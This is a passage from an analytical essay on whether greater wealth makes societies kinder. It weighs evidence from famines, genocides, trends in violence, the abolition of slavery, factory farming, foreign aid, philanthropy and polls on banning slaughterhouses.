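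A made-up example shows how this could starve the most productive regions. Suppose officials expect one region to harvest 100 tonnes and require it to hand over 40, but it harvests only 60. The villagers keep 20 tonnes instead of the 60 they expected. A poorer region expects 60 tonnes and owes 10. It harvests 45, so it keeps 35. Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of famine deaths to this system, and cite another study that attributes about 16% to political radicalism. Their finding that productive regions suffered more is hard to reconcile with Ó Gráda's view that the poorest regions suffered most, though both connect deaths to harvests that fell short.

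A poor harvest in China became a catastrophic famine because of ambition and ignorance. Mao Zedong's government hoped to overtake Britain in 15 years, and local officials reported inflated harvest figures. Ó Gráda distinguishes the leadership's "culpable ignorance" from deliberate starvation. Liu Shaoqi, one of China's most senior leaders, did not grasp the scale of the disaster until he visited his home village in 1961. The government had helped create that ignorance by silencing critics such as the defence minister, Peng Dehuai. Better information would have saved many lives if people had been free to report it.

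Rwanda is the most mixed case. A Hutu faction wanted to keep power during a civil war, and its radio stations told listeners that their Tutsi neighbours were accomplices of the rebels. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that they cited fear of the rebels and pressure from other Hutu more often than long-standing hatred. Prisoners have reasons to play down hatred, so their accounts are not fully reliable on this point. Land was also very scarce, and killers could take their victims' fields and cattle. This may help explain why so many joined in, but poor farmers in other crowded countries have not tried to exterminate a minority.

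Leader Maynard argues that ordinary ideas about security lie behind most mass killings. Leaders persuade themselves and others that a group of civilians is dangerous, guilty of serious crimes and impossible to deal with except by killing. These beliefs can be disastrous even for the perpetrators. Guatemala's military government massacred Maya communities to defeat a guerrilla movement, but the massacres drove many Maya to join it. False beliefs clearly did great damage in such cases, but greater wealth alone would not have made anyone feel less threatened.

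### Violence that seems right to those who commit it

Many perpetrators think they are doing what morality requires. Fiske and Rai (2014), in *Why are people violent?*, argue that this is true of most violence, from corporal punishment and revenge to honour killings and genocide. On their account, people hurt others to protect, repair or end relationships in line with their beliefs about how those relationships ought to be. A father who kills his daughter for dishonouring the family may dread doing it and still believe he must. Fiske and Rai consider most such violence immoral, but they insist that perpetrators have these moral feelings when they act and don't just invent them later as excuses.

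Rai's Quartz article *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality* describes the evidence for this thesis, which he and Fiske drew from records of war, torture, genocide and homicide in many cultures. Such records contain a lot of self-justification, and it is hard to know how much to believe. In *The prevailing wisdom* (2014), Fiske and Rai accept that people usually have several motives at once, and that their thesis would fail if psychopaths committed most violence.

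The theory also defines morality broadly. According to the review in Times Higher Education, Fiske and Rai would explain an armed robbery partly by the robber's wish to get even with rivals and raise his moral standing among his peers, which most people would call pride. Under a narrower definition, the share of violence that counts as moral would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but still large enough to matter. In his foreword to *Virtuous Violence*, the book in which these chapters appear, the psychologist Steven Pinker reports reaching a very similar conclusion from his own study of violence.

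Caring more about morality would not necessarily make people behave well, because a stronger conscience makes them more willing to act on whatever they already believe. A prison guard who thinks heretics deserve torture does more harm if he is dutiful than if he is lazy or takes bribes. Wealth doesn't prevent such harm either, since a rich society can afford to punish more people, and for longer.

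How strongly past atrocities count against trusting human-directed futures depends largely on why the perpetrators thought violence was right. Some acted on false beliefs. A man who shoots civilians because he believes they are plotting to kill his children has a reason to stop once he learns there is no plot. But a father who commits an honour killing may have every fact right. He might still abandon his code after reflection, but history mostly records what people did without much reflection, so it can't settle whether he would.

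### The dispute over declining violence

Pinker set out the main case for improvement in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He estimated that violence caused an average of about 15% of deaths across the prehistoric sites he used, compared with about 3% in the twentieth century, including genocides and man-made famines. European homicide rates fell at least tenfold after the Middle Ages. Governments abolished judicial torture and legal slavery, and the great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War. He credited stronger states, trade, literacy and a growing habit of reasoning about other people's interests, but he did not claim that the decline must continue.

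Critics dispute several parts of this case. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's prehistoric sites overrepresent violent places. The most technical objections concern war, where a few enormous conflicts account for most deaths. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted a power law to 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Above a minimum size, the probability that a war killed more than x people was roughly proportional to x^−0.53. Wars that passed a death toll ten times as high were therefore only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4), so a quiet period is weak evidence about the risk of another catastrophe.

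Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar result from two thousand years of data. They estimated that conflicts killing at least ten million people, adjusted for population, came more than a century apart on average. If such wars occurred at random, once a century on average, the chance of 80 years without one would be e^−0.8, or about 45%. The peace since 1945 is thus about what chance would produce. Clauset calculated that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

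These results do not rule out a real improvement, which could go undetected for a long time because the largest events are so rare. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller challenged Pinker more directly in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force against one another, given their opportunities to do so, and found no general decline over two centuries apart from a drop after the Cold War. He also found that wars had not become less likely to escalate. His work does not challenge the fall in homicide or the end of legal slavery, which are probably the stronger parts of Pinker's case.

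Deaths from organized violence rose between 2019 and 2022, and were still well above the 2019 level in 2024. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) reports almost 75,600 deaths in 2019. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023) reports 120,000 in 2021 and 237,000 in 2022. *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) gives 310,000 for 2022 and 154,000 for 2023, so even modern counts can change by nearly a third. The total was 187,000 in 2024, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026).

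For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports around 244,600 deaths and 65 conflicts involving states, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of these conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold to about 76,500, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but gives a total of more than 255,000 deaths. Both totals equal about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. The Rwandan genocide alone killed roughly 9 to 14 per 100,000 of the world's population in 1994, so the recent rise does not undo the long decline that Pinker described, though it does make it harder to believe that the decline is automatic.

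Pinker prefers rates to totals because rates show how likely a given person is to suffer violence. Rates are a sensible way to judge whether people have become more peaceful, but a falling rate is less reassuring about the distant future. A civilisation with a million times today's population and a thousandth of today's rate of violence would still have a thousand times as many victims.

### Why Britain abolished slavery

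The abolition of slavery is the hardest test for both pessimists and optimists. Slavery was ancient, profitable and widely accepted, yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Estimates in Boston University's *Slave Trade Tables* (2023) show that the first ban achieved little on its own.

| Period | Captives shipped across the Atlantic |
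|---|---|
| 1751–1775 | 1,925,000 |
| 1776–1800 | 2,009,000 |
| 1801–1825 | 1,877,000 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,771,000 |
| 1851–1875 | 226,000 |

Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders kept the transatlantic slave trade close to its peak for decades. British warships captured more than 1,200 slave ships, according to SlaveVoyages, but the trade collapsed only after Brazil, under British pressure, closed its ports to slave ships in 1850. Historians disagree about why Britain worked so hard to suppress the trade.

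Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave an economic explanation for British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the Caribbean sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution, and that British industrialists came to prefer free trade to protection for West Indian planters. In his view, humanitarians helped, but they succeeded because slavery no longer suited the most powerful economic interests. On this account, people can expect similar reforms whenever a cruelty becomes unprofitable. Technology might then end many abuses by making them unprofitable, but profitable abuses would continue, and the reforms would be poor evidence of concern for the victims.

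Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the slave trade while it was still valuable. The sugar colonies accounted for as large a share of British trade just before 1807 as they had decades earlier, and planters were still eager to buy slaves. Other historians, including Selwyn Carrington, have defended the claim of decline, but profit does not easily explain Britain's later policy. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the trade and ending slavery cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. If Drescher is right, a large public can accept a real loss for the sake of distant strangers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people are fixed in their indifference to them.

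Christopher Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. The American War of Independence changed this because each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to restore their moral standing. Quakers and evangelicals then built a national campaign. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, their slaveholders would have joined the Caribbean planters in a much stronger lobby. MacAskill used this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to show that abolition was far from inevitable. The Netherlands offers some support, since it was also a rich trading nation but had no comparable popular movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

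If Brown is right, good values may be common and still have no effect for centuries. Further reform would depend on someone building a movement at a favourable moment, and a society that made its institutions permanent before then would keep whatever injustices remained. Brown's account of the timing seems the most convincing, while Drescher has the better evidence on motive. Economic change may also have made the sacrifices of abolition easier to bear, even if it did not make abolition profitable.

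Britain's sacrifice to end slavery had limits. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. Most Britons who signed petitions against slavery owned no slaves, so the campaign is better evidence that people will accept higher taxes and prices for a moral cause than that they will give up their own property. Slave owners in the American South went to war to keep theirs. Forced labour also continued after legal abolition. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, although this is a much smaller share of humanity than was enslaved in 1800.

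### Victims who could not fight back

Enslaved people did much to end slavery. In 1791 they began the revolution that ended it in Haiti, and tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica in 1831–32, shortly before Parliament voted for emancipation. Rebellions raised the cost of keeping slaves and made it harder for planters to pretend that slaves were content. If reform always depended on such pressure, beings that could not exert it would have little hope of reform.

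Reforms have occasionally protected groups that had not organised themselves but had advocates who organised for them. The British Parliament banned the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to free the slaves, and some of the same people campaigned for both. In 1833 it also barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. The cattle and child labour laws required rather little of most voters. The cattle law forbade beating animals cruelly but left people free to kill and eat them, and factory farming later grew to an enormous scale.

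Nazi Germany's murder of people with disabilities shows both the power of advocates and its limits. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that the regime murdered 250,000 to 300,000 people with disabilities who lived in institutions. Most could not resist, but relatives and clergy protested, and in August 1941 Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing programme. Staff went on killing patients less openly, by starvation and lethal injection. The regime did not want to antagonise German families and bishops during a war. Soviet prisoners had no such defenders in Germany, and far more of them died.

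Moral progress has reached some victims without power, but usually when they had relatives or sympathetic neighbours with power, or when helping them required little sacrifice. Farmed animals and digital minds have no relatives who can vote, and while the historical record gives some reason to expect people to campaign for them, it gives much less reason to expect those campaigns to succeed against a profitable industry.

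### What a single history cannot settle

All this evidence comes from a single course of history. Had the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended in nuclear war, any surviving scholar who plotted deaths over the centuries would see a terrible upward trend. Scholars can find a hopeful trend only in a world that avoided such a catastrophe. Historians can still compare countries and decades, as Drescher and Brown did, but they cannot rerun the eighteenth century without the American war to see whether abolition would still have happened.

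The cases people discuss are also unrepresentative. Atrocities become famous when they are large and leave documents or survivors, and those documents often come from the perpetrators. The slave trade database names thousands of captains and shipowners but almost none of the millions of people they carried. Failed reform movements are harder to study than successful ones. Four large atrocities and one celebrated reform can show which motives can produce great harm or great improvement, but not how often each motive would prevail across all possible societies.

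No past society was nearly as rich as the ones longtermists imagine. Planters bought slaves because they wanted labour, and cheap machines could remove that motive even if people's morals did not improve. Other motives for atrocity, such as fear of an imagined enemy or the belief that some people deserve to suffer, do not depend on a shortage of labour. Abundance might weaken them indirectly by making life more secure, but no society has existed in which people needed nothing from one another, so the historical record cannot show whether it would.

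## What people have done as they grew richer

Average income in the richest countries is more than ten times what it was two centuries ago, and about three thousand people now own over a billion dollars each. If the scarcity explanation is right, people should do less harm and give away a larger share of what they have as they grow richer. Data on farming, foreign aid and charity allow a rough test of both predictions.

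### The satiation argument

Optimists about abundance start from the fact that most selfish spending brings less and less benefit as people get richer. A woman's tenth house adds almost nothing to her life, but the tenth child she saves from malaria matters about as much as the first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, expects advanced AI to make the people who direct society millions or even billions of times richer than today. People that rich could end up spending nearly all their money on doing good, even if they only weakly wanted to.

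In the earlier model of hidden altruism, a person gets 100 ln x from spending x units on herself. Even if her wish to help others is very weak, she will give away most of her wealth once she is rich enough. If she values each unit spent on others at only 0.001 instead of 1, she keeps the first 100,000 units and gives away the rest. She still gives nothing after her wealth rises a thousandfold, from 50 units to 50,000, but with 50 million she gives away 99.8%.

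Matthew Barnett expects people to keep spending mostly on themselves after aligned AI has made them far richer. He pointed out that only 3.1% of the typical American household's spending in 2019 went on voluntary gifts and charity, while most of the rest went on housing, vehicles and other things for the household itself. He thinks people will put their selfish preferences ahead of their altruistic ones whenever the conflict between them is more than trivial.

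One commenter replied that Barnett was looking at far too early a stage. The commenter argued that a million years from now, selfish desires would be easy to satisfy, and moral aims that can absorb any amount of resources would dominate. Barnett answered that it is unclear whether selfish desires can be fully satisfied. Without treating the matter as settled, he wrote that people today are much richer than their ancestors but do not obviously give a larger share of their income to charity.

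Evidence from the incomes people have earned so far can't refute the commenter, because selfish wants might be satisfied only at a higher income. But another model fits present behaviour at least as well. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* mentions that people today act roughly as if they reserved a fixed fraction of their resources for each type of good. Someone whose satisfaction is 97 ln x + 3 ln y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on others, will spend 3% on others whether she has fifty units or fifty trillion. If selfish wants fill up, the share people give should climb steeply somewhere between the middle class and the very rich, whereas if people give fixed fractions, it should stay flat.

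### Animal farming and national income

Farming and fishing harm far more creatures than anything else people do on purpose. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, about eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The total rose by 1.85% in a year when the human population rose by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second, at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

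Governments record fish by weight, so nobody has an exact count. Fishcount, a British site that converts tonnages into numbers of animals, estimates that fish farms killed 130 billion fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The number grew ninefold between 1990 and 2019. Fishcount also estimates that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year between 2000 and 2019, about half of which went into fishmeal and oil.

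The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, estimates that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish worldwide live on factory farms. It warns that the figure for land animals relies heavily on another organisation's numbers, whose method is unclear. There is also no agreed definition of a factory farm. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) explains the American category behind the best estimates, which covers farms that confine large numbers of animals for at least 45 days a year, regardless of floor space. By this standard, about 99% of livestock in the United States live on factory farms, though only 75% of cows do. The 74% figure refers to animals alive at one moment. Since meat chickens live only a few weeks and farmers replace them several times a year, the share of slaughtered animals that came from factory farms is probably higher.

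Farmers commonly take calves from their mothers soon after birth, and castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic (Our World in Data, *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*). Breeders have produced birds that grow so heavy they can barely move. According to World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025), American chickens may live as little as 35 days, 1.3% of their potential lifespan. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that anyone who did such things to a dog would uncontroversially deserve a long time in jail.

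Meat consumption rises with national income, at least until countries become very rich. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) followed 79 countries from 1991 to 2018 and took account of food prices, religion, education and other factors. Consumption of meat protein rose with income, peaked at about 25 grams per person a day, and then fell. The turning points for meat and for all animal protein came at incomes of about $43,000 to $45,000 per person. Only 5–10% of the observations were at incomes that high, so the downward part of the curve is based largely on a few rich countries. Researchers who had studied 35 countries reported in The Conversation a similar tipping point at about $40,000, which six countries had reached.

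A levelling off in meat consumption would be encouraging if it came from concern for animals, but people also have limited appetites, and many worry about heart disease. The study of 79 countries lists animal welfare, health, the environment, dietary fashion and better plant-based substitutes as possible causes. Its theoretical model combines the first three into a single term, so it cannot separate their effects.

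The total weight of meat eaten is also a poor measure of how many animals are killed. The OECD's *Meat* projects that world meat consumption will grow by 12% by 2035, with middle-income countries responsible for most of the growth. Poultry accounts for 29 million tonnes of the increase, or about two thirds. At roughly 2 kg a bird, that means some 14 billion more birds a year. One beef carcass yields as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so people who switch from beef to chicken for their health or the climate increase the number of animals killed, even if they eat less meat overall.

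Richer countries have made some improvements in how they treat farm animals. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012, a reform that a poor country would find harder to afford. But the United States, one of the richest countries in history, raises nearly all its livestock intensively, even though many of the people who buy the meat say they oppose such treatment and some have voted against it. This counts against the view that people mistreat animals because they are poor.

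A narrower version of the scarcity explanation is still plausible. People who give up meat lose a taste they enjoy and meals they share with their families, and a higher salary does not make either loss smaller. Money matters less, since beans are cheaper than beef. If these losses are the real obstacles, meat grown from cells might remove them where wealth has not. That would also mean that a society can become extremely rich and go on doing harm until someone invents a substitute its members like just as much.

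### Aid to distant people

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He reasoned that someone who would ruin his clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond should also give money to save children far away, because distance makes no moral difference.

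Hardly anyone has lived by this principle, and governments have not come close. In the early 1960s the main donor countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in official aid. The share fell to about 0.3% in the 1970s and to little more than 0.2% around 2000, before recovering to 0.37% in 2023. Average income in these countries roughly tripled over the six decades. In 1970 the United Nations set a target of 0.7%, which only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met in 2024. The totals also slightly overstate the donors' generosity, because governments are allowed to count some of what they spend on refugees at home, which made up about 13% of all aid in 2024.

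The recent cuts to aid are the largest on record. According to the OECD's preliminary figures, aid fell to $174 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of donors' income, a drop of about 23% after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. The United States accounted for most of the drop. It cancelled more than 80% of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, and closed the agency in July 2025. Britain is reducing its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence, and Germany and France have also cut theirs. The OECD expected a further, smaller fall in 2026.

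A team led by Daniella Cavalcanti and Davide Rasella projected in The Lancet in 2025 that the American cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The range for the total was wide, from 8.5 to 19.7 million. They compared death rates in 133 countries and territories between 2001 and 2021 according to how much USAID money each received per person, adjusting for income, health spending and other differences, and estimated that the agency had prevented 91.8 million deaths. They then simulated the years to 2030 with and without the cuts.

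The Lancet study's weak point is its comparison between countries. USAID did not distribute money at random, and a country that received more may also have had a more capable health ministry or more help from other donors. The regression would then attribute to USAID lives that others saved. The forecast also depends on how long the cuts last and whether anyone else replaces the aid. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used a different method, dividing American spending on HIV drugs, vaccines and other programmes by the estimated cost of saving a life through each. Their estimate was about 3.3 million lives a year, while the Lancet study implied an average of 4.4 million. Even if the true number is half the lower estimate, American aid was saving well over a million people a year for less than a quarter of one percent of national income.

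The large donors were all still rich in 2025. British ministers cited the threat from Russia, so fear may explain part of their decision to cut aid, but a richer country can be just as afraid. The aid record supports a version of the fixed-fraction model, in which donors give a constant share of their income and growth still helps the poor. If donors give 0.3% of their income and that income triples, their aid triples too.

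Some of that money has done much good. Nearly 13 million children died before the age of five in 1990 and about 4.8 million in 2023, although more children were born in 2023 than in most earlier years. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines in poor countries largely with donors' money, estimates that it has prevented more than 17 million deaths since 2000. Modelling for the Gates Foundation suggested that child deaths rose by about 200,000 in 2025, the first increase this century.

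Aid cannot explain most of the long decline in child mortality. In China, which received little aid for its size, child mortality fell from about 54 per thousand births in 1990 to 7 in 2020 as incomes rose and the government extended basic health care. Parents bought better food and moved to places with clean water because they wanted their own children to live. Forethought quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and baker's regard for their own interest, and observes that self-interest has made humanity enormously richer even though few people aimed at that. This is probably the best reason for optimism in the economic record. It does not extend to farmed animals, which gain nothing from the self-interest of the people who sell their meat.

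### Why people who care may give little

Private giving could understate how much people care. Many people want extreme poverty to end, but each knows that her own donation will barely affect it, and she gets the result she wants if others pay. Forethought calls an outcome like this a moral public good, meaning that many people value it for moral reasons whether or not they helped pay for it.

In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each loses one galaxy of simulations and gains a million galaxies of flourishing civilisations, which makes her a thousand times better off by her own rather selfish standards.

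But each person would do better still if the others switched and she did not. Governments solve this problem by taxing everyone, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would work nearly as well, even with very advanced technology. A single ruler who owned all the galaxies would have nobody to bargain with, so this reason for hope depends on many people sharing power.

American figures partly fit the idea. Total charitable giving in the United States has stayed near 2% of national output since the 1970s, while output per person has more than doubled. *Giving USA*, the standard annual survey, put the total at $592 billion in 2024. Religious organisations received about a quarter of it, international causes 6%, and the environment and animals together less than 4%. Voluntary gifts to international causes came to about 0.12% of output. Americans gave roughly twice as much that year through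 official aid, where, unlike donors, taxpayers could not leave the bill to others. But official aid also buys diplomatic influence, so not all of the difference reflects a wish to help, and even official aid was a very small share of output.

### What billionaires give

If selfish wants are satisfied at some income that people have already reached, we should see it among billionaires. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. With a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

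Whether billionaires give a larger share than ordinary households depends on what the share is measured against. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes the share of wealth that billionaires give as barely greater than the middle class's, but on the figures above it may be smaller. If a family with $150,000 in wealth spends $60,000 a year and gives away 3.1% of that spending, its gifts come to $1,860, or about 1.2% of its wealth, while billionaires give about 0.3% of theirs.

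| Giver | Share given | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Typical American household, 2019 | 3.1% | Spending |
| All American donors, 2024 | About 2% | National output |
| Billionaires worldwide | About 6% | Income, assuming a 5% return |
| Billionaires worldwide | About 0.3% | Wealth |
| Donor governments, 2025 | 0.26% | National income |

Whichever row one uses, there is no sign of the steep climb in giving that satiation predicts. A billionaire may have ten thousand times the wealth of the household in the example and still give a similar share of income. But the annual figures miss postponed gifts. More than 200 of the world's richest people have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, and Bill Gates said in 2025 that he would give away virtually all of his by 2045. If most signatories kept their word, the true share would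 be much higher than 6% of income. The pledge is not binding, though, and many who signed years ago are now richer than when they signed.

Much of the money would do little for the worst off in any case. The largest American gifts tend to go to universities, hospitals and the donors' own foundations. These are often good causes, but funding a business school is weak evidence that a donor would use a galaxy's resources to benefit strangers. The Gates Foundation, which has spent heavily on vaccines and fighting malaria, is unusual in how much of its money goes to poor countries.

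### Whether today's rich are a fair sample

Many billionaires spent decades competing hard and reinvesting what they earned, a path that selects for people who care a lot about winning. Those who give away their fortunes early also drop out of data on billionaires. Chuck Feeney, who made billions from duty-free shops, had given nearly all of it away before he died in 2023 and spent his last years in a rented flat. A survey of living billionaires would have left him out, so such surveys understate the generosity of people who have ever been rich.

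Billionaires' wealth also differs from the kind longtermists imagine. Most of it is shares in companies they want to control, and a founder who sells his shares to buy bed nets may lose control of the company. Billionaires also can't yet buy everything they want for themselves, such as another two hundred years of life. People who could buy that would have more to give but also more reason to keep their money, and Forethought expects advanced technology to create many new ways to spend money on oneself.

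Selection for ambition makes today's rich look worse than ordinary people would be with the same money, but the shortage of things to buy may make them look better. If AI enriches everyone, selection for ambition will matter less. If a few company founders or heads of state end up with most of the power, today's billionaires may be fairly representative of those in power, and their modest giving becomes more worrying.

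### Status competition and wants that never fill up

A person with nine houses gains little comfort from a tenth, but can gain a lot of status if a rival also has nine. Economists call goods positional when people value them for how they compare with what others have. When every competitor doubles their spending, the ranking stays the same and people still want to move up. Forethought gives the far-future example of a person who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a rival. Other selfish desires could also grow without limit, even without rivalry, such as the desire to live twice as long or to have twice as many blissful copies of oneself.

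Another of Barnett's commenters thought that status competition might leave most of the universe to altruists. Suppose 90% of people, weighted by wealth, compete for status and 10% want to create as much good as possible. The first group may bid up land on Earth and the most beautiful stars to very high prices, but these use few resources, so altruists could buy ordinary galaxies cheaply. The argument works if people compete for things like a particular beach in Malibu, but not if they compete for the biggest empire.

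Altruists could also come to own more because people who want to help future generations have a reason to save, and their savings compound while others spend theirs. Forethought takes this seriously but points out that a dynasty obsessed with its own glory can be just as patient. And if people divide up space within a few decades, the savings won't have had time to grow much.

### How far the trends can be extrapolated

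None of these trends comes from an experiment. Countries that grow rich also become more urban and educated, and technology changes what they can buy. Breeding and refrigeration have done as much as consumers' incomes to make chicken cheap. A correlation between income and meat consumption therefore does not show that money made people care less about animals. Most people probably never cared very much, and money let them eat the meat that their grandparents also wanted but could seldom afford.

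Growing richer doesn't necessarily make people kinder or crueler in every respect. Denmark meets the United Nations target for aid. It also slaughters about 2.4 pigs a year per inhabitant, more than any other country according to Faunalytics, although it exports much of the pork. Greater wealth enabled the Danes to do both. When forecasting what people will do with more wealth, it matters whose interests they already count and how much of what they want depends on harming others.

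The flat share of income that people give away is moderate evidence against the satiation argument. Suppose someone starts at even odds between the fixed-fraction model and satiation at some unknown income. If she thinks that satiation, if real, had a 40% chance of appearing by the time people were billionaires, then not seeing it has a probability of 0.6 under satiation and about 1 under fixed fractions. Her odds move to 5 to 3 in favour of fixed fractions. They would move much further if she had expected selfish wants to be satisfied at a few million dollars, as many people with less than that might guess.

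## Stated moral views compared with purchases and votes

Many Americans who buy factory-farmed meat say they want the government to ban factory farming. This difference between people's stated moral views and their behaviour is an example of an attitude-behaviour gap. Judging by their purchases, these shoppers seem to care little about farmed animals, but their stated support for a ban suggests that they care quite a lot and might act on it if that were easier.

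### Surveys on banning factory farms and slaughterhouses

Sentience Institute's *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming* (2017) presents a survey that the think tank ran with the polling company Ipsos. Of 1,094 American adults, 49% supported a ban on factory farming, 47% a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on all animal farming. Fewer than 10% of Americans are vegetarian, but Jacy Reese Anthis, the institute's research director, saw no contradiction between that figure and the survey answers. He said people can eat turkey at Thanksgiving and still want society as a whole to move away from animal farming.

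Some of the other answers are harder to reconcile. Animal Charity Evaluators pointed out that 97% of respondents agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. On these figures, at least 44% of the public held that view and also wanted to ban slaughterhouses, which would take the choice away from almost everyone.

Norwood and Murray (2018) repeated the slaughterhouse question in *Food Demand Survey*, a monthly online poll run from Oklahoma State University, and also found 47% support. They then asked whether people had known that there is no meat without slaughterhouses, and 73% said yes, as Food Dive reported. If all the supporters who hadn't known changed their answer, support would still be about 34% (0.47 × 0.73). According to Illinois Extension (2018), the researchers thought even this figure was an overestimate, though they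 also considered it very high.

Support falls further when the question mentions a personal sacrifice. In a 2019 online survey, about 26% of one group agreed with "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", while about 18% of another group agreed with a version that added "and will stop eating meat". Many people had no opinion. Among those who did, support was 42% for the shorter statement and 24% for the longer one. The 42% is close to the Sentience Institute's results of 45% in 2020 and 49% in 2021, which also exclude people with no opinion.

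Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports still lower support for a ban on slaughterhouses, at 20.4% in its control group and 7.9% in its treatment group. Support can therefore range from nearly half the public to less than a tenth, depending on how researchers ask. Opinions that vary this much are probably not settled values. Most people may never have thought about a ban before someone asked them.

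### Two biases in what people tell researchers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The Sentience Institute tried to limit it by not telling respondents who was behind the survey and not mentioning advocacy. But it chose not to reverse many of its statements, for instance by asking whether people did *not* support a ban, and it acknowledged that this may have been a mistake. Some people agree with almost any statement, so a list that mostly favours animals will exaggerate sympathy for them. The Oklahoma State researchers worried that the order of the questions could also affect answers, because someone who has just admitted to discomfort about how the food industry uses animals may feel awkward defending slaughterhouses a minute later.

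A list experiment can reduce the pressure to look good. Researchers give half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people must agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own view of it. The method needs large samples, because the sensitive answers are mixed in with all the others.

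Hypothetical bias arises because survey answers have no financial consequences for the people who give them. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a study in which residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada said how much they would have to save on eggs before they would vote to repeal their state's cage-free law. None of them stood to receive the savings, so they lost nothing by naming a high figure or refusing at any price. In 2005 the economist James Murphy and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared stated with actual payments. In the median study, people overstated what they would pay by about 35%, though in some studies the exaggeration was several times larger. A bias of the median size would make people's concern look somewhat greater than it is, but would not mean that they had none.

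### Ballots that passed and ballots that failed

A referendum should be a better test than a survey because it has real consequences and people vote in private. Voters have decided several proposals on farmed animals in recent years.

| Place and year | Proposal | Yes vote (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals | 78% |
| California, 2018 | A similar ban, with minimum floor space for each animal | 63% |
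| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within about 25 years and hold imports to the same standard | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Phase out large livestock farms within three years | 15% |

The measures that passed were modest. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of products from laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves that cannot lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around freely. Shoppers could still buy everything they had bought before at a somewhat higher price, and producers had years to adapt. Many of those producers were outside the states that voted. Massachusetts had very few large egg or pig farms, and California gets most of its pork from other states.

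In Denver and Sonoma County, by contrast, voters could identify the people who would lose their livelihoods. The Denver measure would have closed one lamb plant with about 160 workers, and the Sonoma measure threatened about 20 farms, many of them family businesses. The Swiss proposal would have affected farmers across the country, and the government warned that food prices would rise. Swiss welfare law was already stricter than most, so some voters may have felt the problem was largely solved.

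Campaign money also favoured the winning side in the American votes. Supporters heavily outspent opponents in Massachusetts and California, while opponents heavily outspent supporters in Denver and Sonoma. With five different electorates, nobody can say how much of the result was due to money and how much to what each proposal required of people. But the pattern fits the historical record, in which most reforms on behalf of powerless victims required little sacrifice from voters.

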